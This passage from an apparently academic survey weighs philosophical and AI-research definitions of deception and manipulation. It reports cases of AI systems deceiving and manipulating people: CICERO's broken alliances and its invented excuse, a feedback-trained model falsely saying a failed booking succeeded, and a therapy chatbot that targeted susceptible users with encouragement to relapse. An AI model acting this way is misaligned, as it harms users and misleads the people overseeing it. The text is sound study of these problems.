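All three accounts treat deception as a kind of manipulation. This is easier to justify if both require intention, because without that requirement, simple mistakes count as deception and therefore as manipulation.

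### Strategic and non-strategic deception

Jones and Bergen account for mistakes by dividing deception into two kinds. In *non-strategic deception*, a model misleads people incidentally. Their main example is the *hallucination*, a false statement that a model produces because the words are plausible in context. *Strategic deception* is systematic, and an incentive explains it. They consider it more worrying because people with bad intentions could instruct a model to deceive, or a model could do so whenever its goals and its users' interests diverge.

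A single false statement can't show which kind of influence it is, so researchers have to compare situations. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) did this by having 18 language models play a simple game for points. The model chose option A or B and sent the other player a message about its choice. In one version, the other player moved after reading the message, so a false message could win points. In the other, that player had already moved, so a false message could have no effect. Nobody told the models to deceive. Eleven of the 18 misreported their choice significantly more often when the other player had not yet moved.

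The difference in how often a model lied between the two versions is more informative than how often it lied overall. In a competitive game of this kind, an ideally rational player facing another such player would misreport about half the time. A player who picked messages at random would also be wrong half the time, but in both versions.

In this usage, *strategic* means only that behaviour changes with incentives and doesn't imply planning. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Hallucination to Scheming* but set a stricter standard. They call deception strategic only if there is evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents the fact that misleading someone would advance it, and selects its output for that reason. They class the rest as *behavioural deception*, a side effect of training.

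Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that falsely tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack good information, it may agree with the user because its training rewarded agreement, or it may have an objective that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. They conclude that the label for the output depends on the best-supported explanation of it and can't be determined from the output alone.

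The two schemes appear to disagree about how to classify a model that tends to agree with the user. Shi and colleagues normally call this behavioural deception, since the model has only learned a habit. Jones and Bergen count falsehoods as strategic if an incentive explains them, including rewards the model received in the past, so a habit of agreeing that comes from past rewards would seem to qualify. Counts of "strategic deception" from different papers may therefore not be comparable unless the researchers applied the same test.

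### Deciding what is false

Jones and Bergen admit two shortcomings in their definition of deception. One is that it depends on falsity, which is often hard to establish. The end date of a phone plan is easy to look up, but a claim such as "minimum wages increase inflation", one of their examples, is much harder to check. Experts change their minds over time, and societies disagree. Jones and Bergen accept that researchers' idea of the truth will always be provisional and reflect their own biases.

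For some purposes, Jones and Bergen propose testing whether a model can persuade people of either side of a question, which doesn't require researchers to decide which side is true. If a model can convince people that two plus two is four and also that it isn't, its persuasive power doesn't depend on the truth. The test reveals this dangerous ability, but it can't show that a particular message deceived a particular person, so it doesn't solve the problem with the definition.

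### The invented citation

The other shortcoming is that Jones and Bergen's definition of deception doesn't require intent, which departs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Suppose a student asks a chatbot for sources on sleep and memory, and it supplies a non-existent article with a plausible title, authors and journal. Jones and Bergen mention non-existent citations as a typical hallucination, and they call hallucination non-strategic deception. Since their scheme counts all deception as manipulation, it implies that the chatbot has manipulated the student.

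But Jones and Bergen define manipulation as covert influence that exploits vulnerabilities. The student doesn't know that the article is missing, so the influence is in a sense hidden, though nobody has hidden it. It is less clear which vulnerability it exploits. The obvious candidate is the student's trust in anything that looks like a reference. Jones and Bergen suggest something similar when they attribute non-strategic deception to a gap between how reliable a model is and how reliable its users expect it to be.

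If "exploits" only means "works because of", the citation counts as manipulation. But so does a misprint in a railway timetable, which misleads passengers only because they trust timetables, and hardly anyone would call that manipulation. If "exploits" means using a weakness for some end, an accidental citation isn't manipulation. It can't be deception either, because Jones and Bergen define all deception as a kind of manipulation. They therefore can't keep that definition and use "exploits" in this second sense while also counting accidents as deception.

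Google DeepMind's definition avoids this difficulty because an output can manipulate by misrepresenting information, even if it exploits no bias. The made-up article probably counts as manipulative, since it is likely to damage the student's judgement of the evidence. This result is consistent but strange. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a speaker may voice a sincere misconception, lie with malicious intent, or say something false with neither premeditation nor ill will, and that on one view only the malicious lie is deception. They call their broader usage a simplification.

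Jones and Bergen acknowledge the problem and suggest that one might rename non-strategic deception "misleading output" or "incidental falsehoods" and remove it from the taxonomy. This would bring deception closer to its everyday meaning, and the student's chatbot would count as having made an error. They add that manipulation and persuasion could be divided in the same way. A chatbot that flatters everyone because flattery was common in its training data would then be classed separately from one that flatters only customers who are about to cancel.

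Jones and Bergen kept the broad word for two reasons. Researchers frequently don't know why a model produced a falsehood, so sorting by cause would leave many results without a label. Some harms also don't depend on the cause. For example, invented articles pollute the sources people rely on, whatever led the model to produce them.

The second reason is somewhat at odds with their view in 2024 that hallucinations were probably not the main danger. They noted that professional fact-checkers had reviewed 128 claims GPT-4 made in conversations about conspiracy theories and found one misleading and none false. They also argued that random errors are unlikely to spread the same misconception through a whole society. However, Shi and colleagues report that models in earlier studies invented from 6% to over 90% of their citations. Errors also don't have to be random. If a widely used model has the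 wrong end date for a phone plan, it may give thousands of customers the same wrong date.

Later papers have gone in different directions:

- Shi and colleagues keep the invented citation as deception of the behavioural kind. Their definition covers outputs that "systematically" produce or maintain false beliefs, so a single slip might not count, but a habit of inventing sources would.
- *AI Deception* (2025) allows a hallucination to count as deception without proof of intent, but only if it works like a strategy. It must reliably produce a belief at odds with the system's own, lead someone to act on that belief, and bring the system an actual or potential gain.
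- Taylor and Bergen separate deception from hallucination. For them, a falsehood is deceptive if the true answer was available to the model and the falsehood would help it carry out its instructions. Bergen thus uses a narrower definition here than in the review with Jones.
- *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) goes furthest towards the everyday meaning and requires a deliberate attempt to create a belief "that the LLM itself considers false".

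Akbulut and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Google DeepMind's 2024 definitions, now describe both manipulation and deception as deliberate. Read literally, this excludes the accidental citation from both. It also brings back the question of what it means for a language model to act deliberately, which the earlier wording had avoided.

Giving accidental falsehoods a name other than deception seems better for a taxonomy, provided that testers still count them. A tester who finds that a model has cited an invented article can immediately record a false citation and leave the cause open. The tester can call it deception later if a comparison shows, for instance, that the model invents sources mainly when users reward it for citing some.

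## Is manipulation always hidden, and is deception always manipulation?

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, and Jones and Bergen kept that condition. Both teams also treat deception as a kind of manipulation. Philosophers dispute both claims, and the answers affect which of the shopping assistant's messages count as manipulation. If manipulation has to be hidden, the open appeal to guilt doesn't count, however strong it is. The assistant manipulates even a customer who reasons flawlessly when it tells a plain lie about the phone plan, if deception is always manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

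### Manipulation in plain sight

Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, makes the most direct attack on the covertness requirement by collecting cases of manipulation that nobody hides. In one, from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a holiday in New York, and her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous. All weekend he keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes. He knows how guilty this will make her feel, and he thinks she ought to feel guilty. Janice cancels the trip. Klenk adds that Janice may know exactly why her father is doing this, and that she would probably cancel anyway.

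The philosopher Moti Gorin describes a nastier case, in which two colleagues are competing for a promotion and one of them is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival wants her to relapse and doesn't hide it. The rival drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk. After a stressful day she takes a drink. She keeps drinking and misses work, and the rival gets the promotion.

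Klenk also invents online cases. In one, Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, is about to turn 30 and sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but she starts to doubt her plan not to have children.

Zaire's case is the weakest, because someone can understand targeting in general and still not notice what a particular advertisement is doing to her. Janice's case depends on whether her father hides his motive. In an earlier draft by Barnhill, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, the trip was to Brazil, and Mike talked about danger although he really wanted Janice to save her money. The father in the published version is honestly afraid, so the covertness requirement can't be defended by pointing to a hidden motive. Gorin's case is the clearest, since the rival conceals neither the aim nor the method.

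### The reply that the hiding failed

Susser and colleagues suspect that in most such cases someone tried to hide the influence and failed. On their view, we call people who often tempt or guilt-trip others manipulative because they keep attempting manipulation, even though a target who sees through the attempt hasn't been manipulated.

Many guilt trips are plausibly hidden, since they work better when the target doesn't recognize them. But that is a guess about what usually happens, and one fully open case is enough to show that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a teenager who nags a parent to buy a new phone. Both of them know what the teenager wants, and nothing is hidden.

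Susser and colleagues' longer paper treats Barnhill's and Gorin's cases like the openly offered martinis, because the targets were either coerced or gave in to bad reasons, but knew about the influence and could take it into account. This view is consistent, but it fits Gorin's case badly. The recovering alcoholic knows her rival's whole plan, and knowing it doesn't protect her. It is also odd to call her coerced, because an offered drink takes no option away and staying sober remains the rational choice throughout. If she instead gave in to a bad reason, the rival's campaign is the same kind of influence as an honest but weak argument, which seems much too lenient on the rival.

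Klenk also appeals to the philosopher Allen Wood, who thinks much advertising manipulates people without deceiving them and finds this "more appalling than reassuring". If manipulation had to be hidden, Wood would have misunderstood the word. This is modest evidence against requiring hiddenness, since a definition can depart from ordinary usage for a good reason. Ohm's reason was that lawmakers need a distinct practice to ban.

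Klenk also argues that the covertness view puts responsibility in the wrong place. Suppose a car salesperson plays on a buyer's pride by asking what colleagues will think of the new car, and the buyer sees through it. On the covertness view, this isn't manipulation, so whether the salesperson manipulated anyone depends on how alert or lucky the buyer was. Klenk thinks the view suggests that victims who could have noticed should have, and encourages governments to educate the public when they ought to restrain the manipulators.

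This argument is weaker than the cases. Many words for influence apply only when the influence succeeds. A liar whom nobody believes hasn't deceived anyone, but that doesn't make the listeners responsible for the lie. Susser and colleagues can say that the salesperson tried to manipulate the buyer and is just as much to blame, and their idea of a manipulative practice lets a regulator act on the attempt.

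Some AI researchers have relaxed the condition that manipulation must be hidden. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* says only that manipulation "often" operates covertly. *The Hidden Puppet Master* treats hiddenness as a matter of degree and doesn't require every feature on its list. However, it also describes covert pursuit of an undisclosed goal as critical.

### Without covertness, where does coercion begin?

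Klenk concedes that the covertness view solves a problem. Suppose a customer sees what the assistant's guilt appeal is for and switches plans anyway. If she switches willingly, it is hard to say what was wrong with the appeal, and if she switches unwillingly, that sounds like coercion. Neither case seems to be manipulation. Klenk calls this the demarcation dilemma. The covertness view avoids it because the target of a hidden influence acts willingly but doesn't know what is behind the choice.

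One alternative is to measure pressure, as Faden, Beauchamp and King did. Two other writers on medical ethics, Michael Kligman and Charles Culver, use pressure to distinguish manipulation from coercion. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that coercion involves incentives so strong that it would be unreasonable to expect any rational person to resist them. The threat of losing a two-dollar discount is much weaker than that. But pressure can't explain every case of manipulation, because the expensive coat by the shop door puts no pressure on anyone. Most people who defend the pressure view therefore say that manipulation is either pressure or trickery, which leaves it unclear why we use one word for both.

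Klenk's dilemma may also leave out some cases, because people can choose something while believing that they shouldn't. Philosophers call this *akrasia*, or weakness of will. Nobody forced the recovering alcoholic to drink, but she didn't wholeheartedly choose to either. Influence that gets people to act against their own judgement could be open and wrong without being coercive.

### Klenk's indifference view

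Klenk proposes that manipulators want an effect and don't care whether their method shows the target any reasons for it. The test is whether they would have chosen the method even if it revealed no reasons. Klenk applies it to the meditation app Headspace, which sends its users reminders called "Mindful Moments". The reminders aren't manipulative if the designers chose them because they show people why a pause would do them good, but they are if the designers chose them only to keep people using the app.

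Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness" but later changed the term to "indifference". Klenk (2024) explains in *Rethinking Manipulation* that "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators, although a manipulator may plan every step with great care. On this view, manipulation requires neither concealment nor a wish to mislead, which makes the view easier to apply to software.

The border between manipulation and coercion is unsettled. *(Online) Manipulation* allows that coercion may be a kind of manipulation, distinguished by force and a loss of agency. But Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* says that coercers care a great deal about reasons, because a threat works only if it gives the victim a good reason to comply. This is true of robbers, but they presumably care about reasons only because they want the money, and would use hypnosis if it worked as well.

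A more serious objection is that the indifference view counts too much as manipulation. Barnhill's draft compares a homeowner who bakes cookies before a viewing, so that buyers will like the smell of the house, with a baker who puts fresh cookies in an open window. Barnhill thinks that only the homeowner manipulates anyone, but if both are just doing what sells, the indifference view gives no way to distinguish them. Even the assistant's accurate cost comparison, the most innocent of its messages, is manipulative by Klenk's test if the assistant sends it because comparisons bring in commission and would send a jingle if jingles brought in more.

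Klenk accepts that very many sales will count as manipulative but replies that manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents, for example, often get small children to do things without explaining why. *Rethinking Manipulation* nevertheless admits that the view could class too many generative AI systems as manipulative and calls this a key challenge. The reply is consistent, but it makes the label less useful. Klenk wanted to keep the labels so that people could judge many cases at once, but a label that fits both the honest comparison and the guilt appeal doesn't help a customer decide which to resent.

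How the view applies to Janice's father is also less clear than Klenk suggests. Her parents' fear is arguably a reason for her to stay at home, though not a very good one. We can't tell from the story whether Mike keeps mentioning it because he wants her to appreciate that reason, in which case he isn't indifferent, or whether he would have said anything that worked, in which case he is.

### Noggle's trickery view

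The philosopher Robert Noggle looks at what the influence does to the target's state of mind. In his 1996 account, which Werner (2024) examines in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, beliefs, desires and emotions are psychological "levers", each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what people think they have reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most in the situation. A manipulator deliberately moves a lever away from its ideal setting.

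This explains why the guilt appeal is manipulative even though nothing is hidden. A customer who turns down a phone plan has done nothing wrong, so guilt towards a shop's software is misplaced, and it draws attention away from the price. It also explains why some appeals to guilt are acceptable. In another of Barnhill's cases, Janice has embezzled money from her employer, and her father keeps telling her that it was wrong and that she should give it back. Barnhill sees no manipulation here because Janice should feel guilty. The covertness view doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both appeals are made openly.

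To decide what the ideal settings are, Noggle used the influencer's own opinion, because reasonable people disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance. Lying similarly depends on what the liar believes. But Werner imagines a man, Egon, who sincerely thinks that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon lies, flatters and frightens people to get his way, yet by Noggle's standard he never manipulates anyone. Janice's father wouldn't count as manipulating her either, since he thinks her guilt is appropriate. An objective standard would avoid these results, but it would require deciding how much guilt a worried parent's daughter ought to feel.

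Some kinds of pressure don't seem to involve a faulty state of mind. In one of Klenk's examples, a husband who is a terrible cook tells his wife he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he has made. She may correctly believe him and be appropriately frightened.

Noggle (2025) tries to cover such cases with the "Mistake Account". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Noggle holds that all manipulation induces mistakes. Trickery gives people faulty beliefs, desires or emotions, while pressure gets them to choose against their better judgement. The account fits the recovering alcoholic well but the wife less well, because eating a bad lunch to stop someone from hurting himself looks sensible.

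Some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition of manipulation, since every one seems to miss something. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book, also described in the encyclopedia, that manipulation is a *cluster concept*. Cases are more or less typical depending on how far the influence exploits weaknesses, stays hidden, harms the target or departs from what people would expect, among other things. None of these features is necessary, so an open guilt appeal would be a less typical case of manipulation. But Cohen's account sets no sharp boundary, and anyone who has to label a transcript as manipulative or not must draw one.

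Noggle's question of whether the emotion fits the situation seems more useful for judging the assistant's guilt appeal than asking whether anyone hid anything. It leads to the answer most people would expect, and a reader can apply it to the message without knowing what went on inside the system.

### A lie can leave reasoning intact

A customer who believes the assistant's lie that the old plan is about to end, and switches, has reasoned well, because switching would be sensible if the claim were true. In both taxonomies, manipulation exploits weaknesses in how people decide, but it is hard to see which weakness this lie exploits.

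Susser and colleagues' longer paper offers a possible weakness for lies to exploit, which is that people lack perfect information. But everyone lacks information about nearly everything, and customers who trust a shop about the dates of its own plans are not deciding badly. If ordinary ignorance counts as a weakness, every successful lie exploits one, so requiring manipulation to exploit a weakness would not exclude any of them.

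Cohen (2018) argues in *Manipulation and Deception* that some manipulation causes false beliefs without deceiving. On the traditional account, intentionally giving someone a false belief is enough for deception. For Cohen, it also matters how the belief comes about. If this argument is taken to its conclusion, presenting misleading evidence would be deception but not manipulation, because the victim's belief is reasonable given that evidence. Someone who instead disrupts the victim's reasoning would be manipulating without deceiving, even if the victim ends up believing something false.

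The lie about the phone plan would then be deception but not manipulation. Barnhill's draft adapts a contrasting example from the political theorist Robert Goodin. A member of Congress overwhelms the audience with acronyms and obscure programmes, then holds up a chart with a red line pointing down and says that the economy will tank if the bill passes. If listeners form a false belief about the bill, it is largely because they were too overwhelmed to think. This seems to be the kind of manipulation without deception that Cohen has in mind.

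In the summary of a 2016 talk, *Manipulation, Deception, and the Limits of Truthfulness*, Cohen concludes from the distinction that deception always counts against an action, whereas some manipulation is an innocent part of normal human dealings. The summary adds that much of what people call deception is really manipulation of the new kind. *Deceiving versus manipulating*, a reply that defines deception in terms of evidence, argues that such cases are even more common than Cohen thinks, especially online. The moral seriousness of much digital trickery therefore depends on whether Cohen is right that deception "carries heavier moral weight".

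Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, reject Cohen's accounts of deception and manipulation. They argue that someone who deceives under uncertainty need not add a false premise to the victim's reasoning but must manipulate the victim's response. They also argue that some manipulation uses the victim's reasoning without interfering with it. They conclude that deception under uncertainty consists in covert manipulation.

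Klenk retells a case from the Second World War as an example of open manipulation. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to African American soldiers who defected. The soldiers knew this was a trick, and the propagandists knew that they knew, but hoped that white soldiers would be less sure of what their black comrades believed. Distrust spread, and the army withdrew the black units, so the promise worked even though the soldiers it addressed didn't believe it. It is doubtful that this manipulation was open, since the plan relied on white soldiers not knowing what the black soldiers knew.

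Krstić and Saville's conclusion is limited to deception under uncertainty, so it doesn't show that an ordinary lie is manipulation. Krstić has since moved away from the general claim that deception is a kind of manipulation. According to its preface, *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) was originally going to treat deception that way but no longer does.

### Does hiding make manipulation deceptive?

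Klenk argues that if manipulation must be hidden, as the covertness view holds, then all manipulation involves deception in a broad sense, a consequence the view's defenders may not want. Manipulators would have to hide their aims or methods from their targets, and misleading people about one's aims is plausibly a way of deceiving them.

Susser and colleagues count deception as manipulation. If all manipulation were also deception, the two categories would have the same members, and there would be little point in having both.

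They can avoid this by defining deception narrowly, as they do when they describe it as planting false beliefs. Klenk's broad sense counts leaving people ignorant as deceiving them, but the narrow sense requires a false belief. Customers who never wonder why the salad is at eye level have no belief about its placement, true or false, so in the narrow sense the cafeteria manager hides something without deceiving them. Klenk's argument therefore shows that covertness and deception are closely related, but not that one always involves the other.

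### Subset, overlap or separate categories

Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, notes that philosophers have defended both the claim that all deception is manipulative and the claim that all manipulation is deceptive, but rejects both. Susser and colleagues hold the first, or come close to it. Goodin held the second in 1980, when he described manipulation as deceptive interference that goes against what its targets would presumably want. Cohen concludes that manipulation and deception partly overlap.

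AI researchers also define these terms in different ways. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation but don't require manipulation to be hidden. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studies how AI agents influence one another, has no category for manipulation. It separates persuasion, which makes the requested action the one the target prefers, from deception, which gives the target false information, and from coercion, which makes the target act to avoid or reduce negative consequences.

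| Arrangement | The assistant's open guilt appeal | Its plain lie about the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Deception is part of manipulation, which must be hidden (Susser and colleagues; Jones and Bergen) | Not manipulation | Deception, and therefore manipulation |
| Deception is part of manipulation, which can be open (Akbulut and colleagues) | Manipulation, if it deliberately undermines the customer's reasoning | Deception, and therefore manipulation |
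| Manipulation is part of deception (Goodin) | Neither | Deception, and also manipulation if it goes against what the customer would want |
| The two overlap (Cohen) | Manipulation without deception, if manipulation can be open | Deception, but manipulation only if it does more than supply a false premise |
| Separate processes (*Inter-Agent Influence*) | Persuasion, or coercion if guilt counts as a cost | Deception |

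The cases fit best with the view that manipulation and deception overlap. The guilt appeal can work on a customer who believes nothing false, and the lie can work on one who reasons perfectly. Some messages both deceive and manipulate. If the assistant falsely says that the plan ends in ten minutes, it gives the customer a wrong deadline and also rushes them, which would impair their decision even if the deadline were real. If it falsely says that the plan ends on 31 March, it still gives a wrong date but leaves the customer time to think.

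Treating deception as a kind of manipulation has a practical advantage, because a rule against manipulation then also covers lies, whereas if the two only overlap, the rule has to name both. But it also obscures a difference between the abilities that deception and open manipulation require. As *Inter-Agent Influence* points out, a deceiver has to work out what the target can't check and keep a false story consistent. An open appeal to guilt requires neither, so a model could be good at one and poor at the other, and a single score for manipulation wouldn't show which. The same paper notes that an agent can combine these processes, for instance by using deception and coercion together to convince its target that there is no other option.

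## Can a machine deceive or manipulate without intending to?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the traditional definition of deception requires the deceiver to intentionally cause someone to believe something that the deceiver knows or believes is false. Philosophers disagree about how much of this is necessary. Suppose Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul expects to hear about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say that Steffi has deceived Paul by accident, but many others would say that she has only misled him, because they think deception has to be intentional.

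The belief requirement is easier to give up. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Some philosophers count this as deception, although Michael never believed it was dangerous. By the same reasoning, the shopping assistant could deceive a customer about the old phone plan without having any belief about it, but it would still have to intend the customer to believe something.

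Intent is hard to establish for a language model, since researchers disagree about whether models intend anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), which discusses research on the inner workings of models, describes two responses. Researchers can weaken the definition of deception until it no longer requires beliefs or intentions, or they can look for something in the model that works like beliefs or intentions.

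### Deception as a pattern of false beliefs

In *AI Deception* (2023, not the 2025 survey of the same name), Park, Goldstein and colleagues use a weaker definition of deception that doesn't require a system to literally believe or want anything. They call a system deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user. The philosopher Christian Tarsney goes further and judges what a model writes by its effect on the reader.

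Park and colleagues' main example is CICERO, which Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and conquest. Meta tried to train it to be "largely honest and helpful". In one game, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would help defend it. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany they could attack. CICERO made the plan before the promise, so it can't simply have changed course later. Another time, after its servers went down for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

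Park and colleagues are interested in the risk from such messages, which can be recognized without settling whether CICERO has a mind. But they also think there are good arguments that some AI systems have beliefs and goals. They appeal to *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of. For example, mammals and octopuses can both feel pain, although their brains are very different. If the goal of winning best explains CICERO's messages, many functionalists would take that as evidence that CICERO had that goal. Others would also want evidence of the right kind of internal representations.

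Some critics think that language models only play roles, and that a different prompt produces a different character. Park and colleagues reply that a system can learn to play deceptive roles, sometimes unexpectedly, and that this can also do harm. They seem right about the harm, but their reply leaves open whose goal the deception serves.

The phrase "some outcome other than the truth" makes Park and colleagues' definition too broad. They include models that repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Developers first train language models to imitate text, not to be accurate, so almost any mistake that is common in the training text could count as deception. The definition excludes one-off errors, but it doesn't distinguish repeating a common error from bluffing.

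### Belief and intention in a war game

The computer scientist Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues defined belief and intention by how an agent behaves. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies these definitions to small games. It describes each game with a causal model that records what each player can observe, which events affect which others, and what each player gains.

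In this framework, an agent believes a statement if it acts as though it had observed the statement to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the statement to be false. To test whether an agent intends an outcome, we imagine that the outcome is guaranteed whatever the agent does. If the agent would then be willing to switch to another policy, it was following its original policy to bring about that outcome.

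One agent deceives another about a statement if three conditions hold:

- it intentionally causes the other agent's decision;
- the other agent falsely believes the statement;
- it does not believe the statement itself.

In the war game, a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak 10% of the time. The defender knows which it is, but its opponent sees only whether it defends or retreats. The opponent wants to attack weak defenders and leave strong ones alone. The defender gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and another 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

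Since most defenders are strong, the opponent does best to leave anyone who defends alone and attack anyone who retreats. A weak defender then has these choices:

| What the weak defender does | Points if the opponent attacks those who retreat | Points if the opponent never attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Defends (bluffs) | 2 | 2 |
| Retreats (is honest) | 1 | 3 |

The weak defender gets 2 points for bluffing and 1 for an honest retreat, so it bluffs. If it were guaranteed not to be attacked, it would get 3 points for retreating and would stop bluffing. It therefore bluffs to prevent the attack, which meets the condition about intention. The opponent acts as it would if it had seen that the defender was strong, and it would have attacked if it had seen weakness, so it falsely believes that the defender is strong. The defender doesn't share that belief, so all three conditions are met.

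These definitions are exact enough for a computer to check, but they only loosely fit what we ordinarily mean by belief. The opponent may know that one defender in ten is bluffing and decide that attacking isn't worth the risk. Similarly, someone who leaves an umbrella at home because there is a 10% chance of rain acts as though it will stay dry, without quite believing that it will. More strangely, the bluffer has no belief about its own strength by this definition, even though it can observe it, because it defends whether it is strong or weak. It satisfies the third condition for the same reason as Michael at the bridge.

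Applying the method to a chatbot is also much harder, because nobody can list every situation it might meet or what it could gain in each. But we can still run the basic test by changing whether a falsehood would achieve anything and seeing whether the model still produces it, as Taylor and Bergen did by changing when the other player moved.

### How a system gets an incentive nobody chose

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, turn to manipulation and separate four things that definitions of it tend to combine:

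- *incentives*: whether changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would increase the system's reward during training;
- *intent*: whether the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective;
- *covertness*: how far people are unaware of the way the system is trying to change them;
- *harm*: whether the influence leaves people worse off.

An incentive to change people can arise without anyone wanting it. Suppose a company trains a recommender system, which chooses posts for its users, to get as many clicks as possible over several months. What users see now affects what they like later, and therefore what they click on. The system can then get more clicks by changing its users, for instance by making them more predictable, than by serving their present tastes, even though the company never decided to change anyone's preferences. It might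 lead users into a long video series that they keep watching only because they have already put so much time into it.

Carroll and colleagues use a diagram of what affects what to find whether a system has an incentive to control a person's preferences. It does if a path runs from the system's actions through those preferences to its reward. The system may still not act on this incentive, because it lacks the data or ability, or because it never found the behaviour that would increase its reward during training. Optimizing over a longer period gives it more opportunities to change preferences, since a single recommendation doesn't make anyone addicted to an app.

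The concept of intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives, but researchers disagree on how to measure it. Under one proposal, inspired by criminal law, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Foresight is the difficult condition to check in a language model, because the model's representation of the world is encoded in billions of numbers that are hard to interpret.

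A definition of manipulation that leaves out intent can count accidents. During training, systems try actions at random, and one of these might happen to be covert, harmful and well rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think a definition would be too lax if it called this manipulation when the system did it only once, by accident. They don't settle whether a definition should include intent.

Harm is no easier to define. If any significant change in a person counted as harm, a news service that informs its readers would be harmful, and so would a program that chooses the order of maths exercises to help students learn, because both have to change what people believe. It seems better to measure the four axes separately than to combine them into a single definition, because a developer can remove an incentive without first proving intent.

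### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards a model for pleasing its users. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users and gave the ratings.

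In one setting, simulated users asked the assistant to book something, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the error and tended to give the assistant a bad rating if it mentioned it. The assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded it for encouraging them. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them to do it.

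Real therapy clients would presumably not all reward harmful advice, so the researchers made only some of the simulated users susceptible. When just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognize them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour with them, while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The susceptible users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, but the model could also learn to target users by other differences in background. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the model trained with 2% susceptible users and the original model.

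When Williams and colleagues let a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Sometimes it described manipulating or deceiving the user for the user's own benefit. Williams and colleagues drew no firm conclusion about intent from this, because what a model writes as its reasoning may not be what produces its answer, and the training seemed to have distorted the reasoning to fit whatever earned a reward.

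In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to win sales, votes or social media engagement from simulated audiences, while instructing them to stay truthful. Misbehaviour such as misrepresenting products or inventing news increased in 18 of 20 comparisons. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of one model's social media posts, but the other model's posts became more accurate. In one of the sales tests, misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4% of pitches, although the model sold hardly any more. Falsehoods that increase during training for sales therefore do not necessarily increase sales.

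Real users can create the same incentive. OpenAI reported in May 2025 that an update to ChatGPT on 25 April had made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. This and other changes had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example because Claude confirmed a persecution fantasy or wrote every message a user sent to a partner. The most common severe risk was to users' beliefs, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential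 for such harm got more thumbs-up than average. So a company that trained on these ratings alone could reward the harm without meaning to. The study doesn't show that Anthropic's training had this effect, and some users may really want to defer to a chatbot.

### Can technology manipulate on its own?

Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) presents an argument that an algorithm can manipulate susceptible users even if neither it nor anyone at the company meant to exploit them. In its example, an engineer at Instagram wants to show people videos they will find interesting and measures interest by how long they watch. The algorithm ends up showing everyone extremist propaganda, along with advertisements for guns. Both sympathetic and horrified viewers keep watching. The engineer never expected this, so it is odd to say that the engineer manipulated the viewers.

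Defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, whatever its source, covers too much. Suppose Daniel, who has been sober for three months, sees a stranger in a restaurant who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and is suddenly overcome by a desire to get drunk. The stranger has influenced Daniel without engaging his reason, but hasn't manipulated him.

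Under the proposed solution, behaviour is manipulative if it tends to bypass people's reason and occurs partly because it does so. The algorithm shows extremist videos partly because they tend to keep people watching longer than they would rationally choose to, whereas the stranger's effect on Daniel does not explain why the stranger looks that way.

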